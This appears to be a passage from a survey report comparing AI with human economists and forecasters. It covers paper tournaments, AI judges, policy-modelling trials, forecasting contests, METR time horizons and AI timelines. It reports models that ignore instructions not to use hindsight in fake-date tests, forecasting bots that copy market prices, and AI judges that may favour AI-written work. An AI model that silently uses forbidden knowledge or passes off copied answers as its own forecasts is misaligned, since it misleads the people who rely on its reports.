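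In February 2026, Big Muddy Blog reported that the AI papers were winning 3.5 percent of their matches against human ones. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported that by April the human papers were winning 82.9 percent, which leaves about 17 percent for AI. The AI papers' win rate rose about fivefold in two months, but the judge also changed, from Gemini 3 Flash to the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A weaker judge is probably worse at telling good papers from bad ones, and that alone would push the win rate towards 50 percent.

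In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) used another measure, the Elo rating system from chess. On 13 April the published papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. On the usual chess scale, a player 480 points behind wins about 6 percent of games. The AI papers' overall win rate can be higher because the best of them win far more often than the average one.

The comparison is demanding because most papers by human economists would not get into either journal. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers to the pool, which would better show how AI compares with an ordinary economist. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of such systems, quotes the project's warning that nobody should base policy on its papers, because none has been peer reviewed.

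### Why the AI papers lose

Li scored 912 of the AI papers and 41 of the published ones separately for idea and execution. To isolate the idea, Li had a language model condense each abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words without the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was "exceptional", or good enough for one of the five leading journals. The average estimate was 47.1 percent for the published papers and 16.5 percent for the AI papers. For execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and rated them from 1 to 5 in six areas.

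| Area | Weight | AI papers | Published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for isolating cause and effect | 25% | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| Statistical methods | 20% | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Robustness checks | 20% | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Data quality | 15% | 4.03 | 4.85 |
| Explaining why an effect occurs, and where else it would hold | 10% | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| Writing | 10% | 4.58 | 4.88 |
| Weighted average | | 3.84 | 4.38 |

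The AI papers were about as good as the published ones at robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions. They were weakest at explaining why a policy has its effect. Part of the gap in data quality may come from the project's rules, which limit its agents to public data, while academics often negotiate access to confidential government records.

Li attributes 71 percent of the overall gap to ideas and 29 percent to execution. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of scores gives 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and 2.23 is 71 percent of their sum.

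The AI papers' ideas are probably weaker, but the 71 percent figure deserves little weight. A third of the execution gap comes from the strategy for isolating cause and effect, which Li counts as part of the idea in the introduction. The models that scored the ideas were trained mostly on decisions about management research. One rated 73 percent of the published papers exceptional, although only nine came from the *American Economic Review* and Li's scale puts the other journal a tier lower. A paper's place in the tournament correlated more strongly with its execution (0.40) than with its idea (0.22), so better ideas alone might not win many more matches.

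Seven of the 912 AI papers, or 0.8 percent, beat the median published paper on both scores. Only about a quarter of the published papers would do so, because half beat the median on each score and the two scores are nearly unrelated.

The AI papers also use a narrow range of methods. Difference-in-differences is the main method in 74 percent of them, compared with 24 percent of the published papers. Li suspects that this weakens their ideas, because a system that searches for policy changes to compare will address only questions that such comparisons can answer. If so, some of the weakness comes from how the Zurich team built the system, and a different design could reduce it without a better model.

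Zampa tested whether the AI papers do better on well-studied topics. To measure how well studied each topic is, Zampa compared the paper's abstract by meaning with 1.67 million others in economics, then averaged exp((*s* − 1)/0.1) over the 100 most similar, where *s* is the similarity (1 for identical texts). An abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37, and one with 0.7 for only 0.05.

AI papers in more crowded areas did better. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more Elo points, enough to turn an even match into a 56 percent chance of winning. For published papers the increase was 11 points, which could easily be chance. Zampa tentatively concludes that agents work best when their training data include plenty of similar research to follow. But the evidence for a difference between AI and people is weak. With only 41 published papers, the true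 increase for people could be as high as 56 points, although the TrueSkill scores show a clearer difference. The effect is also small next to the 480-point gap between the two groups, so choosing familiar topics would close little of that gap.

### Whether AI can judge economics

All the APE results depend on AI judges, and so does the most striking part of Grundl's study. Grundl had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each compare the same 300 groups of four submissions on the DACA question, with one human submission and three AI submissions in each group. All three judges produced the same average ranking, with GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Opus 4.6 third and the humans last. Opus ranked its own work third, so the judges were not simply favouring their own work. They could still all be biased towards the way AI writes and organises an analysis.

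In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked the researchers behind 44 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how much each would help to improve it. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from tools in which several agents debate, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. The respondents preferred the single-pass report, although one of the debating tools had used about thirty times as many tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

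Some authors also ranked the referee report they remembered receiving from their journal. They usually put it first and never last, whereas three AI judges almost always put the real referee report last. The authors knew that this report came from a human referee and may have given it extra credit for that. But one AI judge, Gemini, also differed from the authors on the three AI reports, whose origin was hidden. It would have put one of the debating tools first, even though no model from its family had written any of the reports, so a rule against models judging their own work, which APE follows, would not have prevented this disagreement.

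If AI models share a taste in papers, that could explain why the humans came last in Grundl's tournament. In APE's, the judge already prefers the human papers, so a judge without that taste would presumably prefer them by more. Zampa cautions that the APE judge may have seen the published papers or earlier drafts in training and may favour them for that reason. In February, the Zurich team planned to generate 1,000 papers and have people evaluate them, which would be a much better test. But human graders have limits too, since the experts in Miao and colleagues' study passed most of the reports that reached opposing conclusions.

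### An AI assistant against human modellers

Senior economists graded a trial of RIAPA-AI, an assistant for policy analysis in low- and middle-income countries. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) built it around a computable general equilibrium model, a system of thousands of equations that represents a whole economy. If a harvest fails in the model, food prices, wages, imports and household incomes all adjust until supply and demand balance again. Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling* that a language model turns the user's question into inputs for the equations and writes up the results. Conventional software solves the equations, and the language model cannot change them.

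The trial used 80 scenarios for Kenya, mostly increases or decreases of 10 or 20 percent in taxes, world prices, farm productivity and the like. IFPRI gave ten scenarios each to eight human modellers, half of whom had doctorates in economics. RIAPA-AI and an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, also worked on the scenarios. Three senior economists had to agree on every score.

RIAPA-AI got full marks on everything. For correctness, the human modellers got full marks on 56 of 60 graded scenarios (93.3 percent), and Gemini got full marks on 60.5 percent. Gemini did worse at tracing who gains and who loses, with full marks on 38.2 percent. RIAPA-AI took about two minutes per scenario, and the human modellers took up to 75.

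One scenario was a 20 percent fall in the productivity of cereal farming, as in a severe drought. Gemini estimated that the economy would shrink by between 1 and 2 percent, not far from the economic model's figure of 0.83 percent. It also predicted that rural households would suffer most, as many people would guess, but in the economic model the urban poor suffer most because they buy their food. Rural households in Kenya sell more crops than they buy, so the higher food prices that follow a poor harvest make up for part of their loss.

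The AI and the human modellers nearly tied. The humans made four minor omissions, such as leaving petroleum out of an energy price shock, which Mukashov and colleagues blame on fatigue from doing so many scenarios. The institute tested its own product, and one of the three graders works there.

Gemini's low scores are harder to interpret because they partly measure whether an answer stays within the IFPRI model, not only whether it is right about Kenya. The graders failed some of its answers for describing effects that the model's equations do not include, such as parents taking children out of school after a crop failure because they can no longer pay the fees, though real families might well do that. RIAPA-AI and the human modellers had an advantage because they both used the IFPRI model. The trial does show that a language model that uses a good economic model can handle well-defined policy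 questions about as well as experienced specialists, and much faster.

### The choice of question

IFPRI's own staff wrote the 80 scenarios. Mukashov and colleagues say that professional economists must still oversee scenario writing, because choosing a realistic shock requires knowledge of the country and of what the model can handle. They are working on a tool to help users with it.

Most of these trials test one of the five parts of economic judgement, estimating cause and effect from data. Given a set question, AI agents can already produce estimates much like those of human researchers. RIAPA-AI also has to apply theory, and it does half of an adviser's job by listing who would gain and who would lose. It does not have to assess whether the gains are worth the losses, or explain the value judgement behind a recommendation. None of the trials requires a forecast that later events could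 prove wrong.

Only Project APE offers much evidence on whether AI can choose a good research question, and that evidence is indirect. A person selects the policy area and perhaps the method before the agent starts. Li's scores for the ideas come from models that predict where a paper would be published, and journals are an imperfect guide to which questions matter. In 1990, a study of whether minimum wages reduce employment could easily have looked like a small addition to a settled subject, and a model trained on earlier publication decisions might have rated it that way, but Card and Krueger's work on that question later changed the field. In a more convincing test, economists would compare questions from AI agents and from colleagues without knowing the source, carry out the best studies from each group, and see which results other researchers used over the following years.

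## How AI does at forecasting and at paid professional work

Forecasting avoids several problems with the exams, polls and papers described so far. When a forecaster gives a probability that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates next month, nobody knows the answer yet, so an AI cannot have memorised it. The score also doesn't depend on an examiner's taste. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) listed the first advantage when it launched FutureEval, a benchmark that compares AI with human forecasters.

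The simplest way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of a rate cut scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the Fed cuts and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. A single score means little, because events with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen, so contests average scores over many questions.

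### The contests of 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast the answers to the same questions. There are about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third. In the next Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that no AI had won before. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

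Luck can greatly affect results on only fifty questions, and the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. FutureEval is a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters answer questions that the bots also answer, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The last column below converts each season's average score into a typical case.

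| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, if the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

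Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Averaging the forecasts of several bots closes much of the gap, because the best bots make different mistakes. Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in the spring, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

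Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems had come close to matching them by August 2026.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, measures AI systems against superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on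 later questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. This matters to anyone who wants advice, because no market exists for most of the questions a government asks.

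Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test on Fed decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance at 100 percent, the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. On the Brier score, a forecast of 100 percent does only 0.014 better than one of 88 percent if the event happens and 0.226 worse if it doesn't, so one failure cancels about sixteen successes. The company also says that Metaculus's professionals beat the bots "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in either season of 2026.

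### Forecasting the economy

Few of these questions concern the variables that economists forecast for a living. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) compared AI with economists on those variables in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. For this survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about forty forecasters each quarter to predict growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures. Hansen and colleagues looked up the panel members' education, jobs and employers, and told GPT-4o mini to answer as each of them. They also gave it the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

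For the years 1999 to 2023, the AI panel was usually more accurate than the real panel of economists at forecasts one to four quarters ahead. Its average error on the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead was 1.15 percentage points, against 1.21 for the economists. Much of this skill came from the economists' own earlier forecasts, which the AI was given. When the researchers removed the biographies and the current data, the AI's errors on real GDP rose by 8 to 37 percent. When they also removed the earlier forecasts, the errors rose by 53 to 757 percent, depending on how far ahead the model was forecasting.

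A more serious problem is look-ahead bias, in which a model predicts an event, such as the 2008 recession, that its training data already describes. Hansen and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini's training data runs to October 2023, so it probably covered nearly every quarter the model was forecasting. They told the model to ignore later events, and tested its memory by asking it to recall the true figures. Its errors in recalling real GDP were 38 times as large as its errors in estimating GDP for the current quarter. That makes it unlikely that the model was copying exact numbers, but it may still have used what it had learned about which years were bad.

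One of their results does look like hindsight. The Fed kept short-term interest rates near zero from the end of 2008 until December 2015. During those years the human panel kept expecting a rise within a year, as people without hindsight reasonably might, while the AI forecasts stayed near zero until rates rose.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, test for this bias by giving a model the same statistics twice, once with the true date, such as May 2005, and once with a date in February 2030. Both times they tell it to use no knowledge from after May 2002. A model that follows this instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts both times. They ran each version 100 times for 80 different dates on three leading open-weight models, and all three failed. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. For 2010 to 2012, the models almost always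 forecast interest rates near zero when they had the true date, but often forecast higher rates when they had the 2030 date. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model might have other reasons to treat 2030 differently, but hindsight is the most likely explanation.

Researchers have other ways to separate memory from skill. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model what it remembers, then checks whether its forecasts are unusually good where its memory is strong. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, whose training data end later, to see whether GPT-4o outperforms GPT-3.5 in the months that only GPT-4o's training data cover.

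The safest way to test AI forecasting is to use events that happen after the model's training. Hansen and colleagues did this for 2024 and got mixed results, with the median economist often beating the median AI forecaster. A few quarters are too few to show which forecasts better, but the AI had a clear advantage only in years that its training data could have covered.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger live test in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026). Statistical agencies publish most economic figures weeks after the period they describe, so central banks and investors want "nowcasts", which are estimates made before the figures are released. Between December 2025 and May 2026, four AI agents with web search produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators. Zhao and colleagues compared these nowcasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional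 economists.

Their main score gives more weight to figures that move share prices. Suppose the economists' consensus for inflation is 3.0 percent and a model's nowcast is 3.1 percent. If surprises of that size have usually cut share prices by 0.3 percent, the nowcast implies a 0.3 percent fall and the consensus implies no change. If shares then fall by 0.5 percent, the squared errors are 0.04 for the model and 0.25 for the consensus. The model's score is (0.25 − 0.04)/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.72, where zero would be a tie.

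GPT-5 scored 0.004 over all the indicators, roughly a tie with the economists, and the other three agents did somewhat worse. A tie is a good result because few forecasters match the Bloomberg consensus consistently. But this measure makes a tie easier to achieve, because share prices move for other reasons even in the 35 minutes around a release, which pulls every score towards zero. The agents did well on production and housing and badly on consumer prices. In simulated betting on inflation, the Bloomberg consensus and the Cleveland Fed's nowcast beat all four agents, while three of the four beat the Atlanta Fed on GDP. The betting results cover only two monthly windows, and all 1,423 bets GPT-5 placed in one of the GDP windows depended on the same published number.

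A follow-up in July and August 2026 suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on how people set it up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 working alone, while a team of agents using the same model, including one that checked the others' work, scored 0.020. The lone agent predicted surprises about 60 percent larger than the real ones and got their direction right only 38 percent of the time. The team stayed much closer to the consensus and got the direction right 54 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so a newer model may do better.

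### Paid projects

Professionals mostly earn their living by producing reports, designs and software that a client will accept. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents directly on this kind of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

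The best AI, at 41.3 percent, still falls short on most projects, but the human score to compare it with is below 100. A second, equally skilled freelancer would also do worse than the original on some of the same projects.

AI scored far higher from the start on OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers tasks from 44 occupations, than on the freelance projects. GPT-5 matched or beat a professional on 38.8 percent of GDPval tasks but only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests.

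A GDPval task is usually one well-defined piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, legal memo or slide deck, and the model receives the instructions and files it needs. These tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects take about 29. Many of the freelance projects also require video, audio or 3D models, which have been harder for language models to produce and check than text. Longer projects give an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole result. Some forecasters extrapolate "time horizons", which are based on this link between length and failure.

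The tests are also marked differently. GDPval's graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the one they prefer or call it a tie. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win or tie at least half the time. In the freelance test, the work has to satisfy a client, so an attractive building plan with one missing file may fail.

Neither test covers economists, though GDPval includes accountants and financial analysts. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent matters for economic judgement mainly because empirical research is also long, messy work in which one early error can ruin the result.

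### Advice that takes years to judge

A minister considering a $15 minimum wage needs a conditional forecast of what will happen to employment if the law passes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts in the field think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, although a new test is under way.

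Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Suppose states tend to raise their minimum wage when jobs are plentiful. A forecaster who predicts high employment in the states that raise it will usually be right, even if the increases destroy some jobs, but the minister wants to know how the increase itself affects employment. The institute's researchers plan to study this problem in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. An AI that cannot isolate the effect of a decision in the game would be a poor adviser, though success there may not carry over to a real economy.

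Questions in the Metaculus Cup also extend only about four months ahead, whereas the effects of a minimum wage on training, prices and business location can take years to appear. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over such periods, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Success at short-term forecasting may also not carry over to every subject, since skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

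Freelance projects also don't test long-term judgement. A client can check a finished dashboard in an afternoon, but a plan for a pension system may look excellent for a decade before its flaws appear. If the best AI of December 2026 makes a five-year forecast, nobody can score it until the end of 2031, when governments will be consulting much newer systems. They will have to use older models' records and the new systems' results on short-term questions to decide how far to trust the new systems' long-term advice.

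## Timelines drawn from measured trends

Test scores measure how good AI is now, but predicting when it will reach expert level also requires knowing how fast it is improving. Forecasters usually pick a quantity that has grown steadily for years, decide what value would count as expert-level, and extend the trend to that value.

### From computing power to measured ability

The best-known forecast of this kind from before the chatbots was based on trends in computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the estimate on rough figures from nature, called "biological anchors". A human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so growing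 into a competent adult takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. Evolution needed far more to produce the brain, about 10⁴¹ by Cotra's estimate. Cotra weighted these and several anchors in between, then worked out when a developer could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, software improved and budgets grew. The median date was about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra brought the median forecast forward to about 2040. The lifetime anchor soon looked too low, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at more than ten times that anchor, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. The other anchors are so many orders of magnitude apart that the forecast date depended heavily on the weight given to each. Once AI could do useful work, forecasters could measure its ability directly. Cotra now works at METR, which produces the most widely discussed measure.

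### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are poor for tracking long-term progress because AI systems soon get nearly everything right, and nobody can compare scores on the old test with scores on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains METR's solution, which is to rate each task by how long it takes a human expert, so that a ten-second task and an eight-hour one are on the same scale.

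METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors with about five years' experience attempt them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program checks whether it succeeded. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

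odds of success = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its results imply a *β* of about 0.6. Four to the power 1/0.6 is about 10, so its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

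A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, when its horizon was measured at a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

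*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which came out six months before Opus 4.6. The measured doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The first two columns below come from an update in which METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The other columns are simple extrapolations that assume a 2,000-hour working year.

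| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | When a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 becomes a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Late 2027 |

The horizons are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it fails. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours, because failures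 on easy tasks flatten the curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks.

Such errors have a fairly small effect on projected dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic mistake in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a date by about five months at the 131-day rate. One bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might change the rate. If METR's strongest contractors took the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and AI would be improving faster than the trend line indicates.

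Even forecasters who know the data well have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable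 Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than coding. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models were run on the benchmarks used for each. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

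Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 had the top score in June 2026, at 162.5. At the same pace, the record would have reached about 168 by November, but Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

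Two releases are weak evidence of a lasting change of pace, particularly since scores near the top are uncertain by about three points either way. Further evidence is that METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, where the company's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But part of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals, and catching up is weak evidence of how fast the best models are improving.

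A steady rise on this index implies exponential growth in METR's horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This match is only a consistency check, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

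The index is more useful for measuring pace than for setting a date, because nobody knows what score would correspond to an expert economist. A measure such as "a year of a programmer's work" at least describes something recognisable.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines several trends in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. It forecasts three milestones:

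- **Automated Coder:** an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** an AI far better than the best people at such tasks.

TED-AI is the relevant milestone for economic judgement, because it would have to match top economists. An Automated Coder might be no better than today's models at advising a minister.

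The simulation tracks "effective compute", the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If researchers can get the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. It grows faster as AI does more of the research. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and at first the group based this estimate on METR's time horizon. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

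| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. METR's enlarged test showed faster growth, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had continued the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

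In August the AI Futures Project changed its method much more than its dates, adding two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One uses revenue, since a leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work, in this case coding at an AI company. All three methods produced similar dates, and the group gives uplift the most weight.

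The agreement between the three methods justifies only a little more confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and already had views about the answer. Kokotajlo takes it as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming those views, and that Lifland saw the results of a simple uplift model before choosing the uplift inputs. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the simulation was too confident. With Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, which Halstead lowered to 60 and 80 percent.

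All the August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The dates would be later if governments or companies slowed development.

### Working through the uplift model

The simple uplift model needs only three numbers. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, so an AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1x, and uplift minus one measures what the AI adds. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one.

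Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take it to 16, and reaching 19 takes another quarter of a doubling. At five months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to about May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Target | Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
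| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |

The target uplift affects the forecast date least, which is this method's main advantage over time horizons. Even if an Automated Coder needs 32x uplift, the median in the full simulation, the date moves by only four months. The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is weak. In surveys of Anthropic staff, estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

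The two surveys are not very comparable. The earlier figure is a median from heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. Small errors in uplift also change the doubling time a lot when uplift is close to 1x. If the true starting uplift had been 1.5x, uplift minus one would have grown only sixfold, and the doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of 2. The starting point for the forecast is uncertain too. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study that it believes was biased downwards, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

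### Which horizon is long enough, and whether growth will speed up

The AI Futures Project turned to uplift because it is unsure which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one based on a personal judgement about what such an AI would need, though at four months per doubling this brings the date forward by only about six months.

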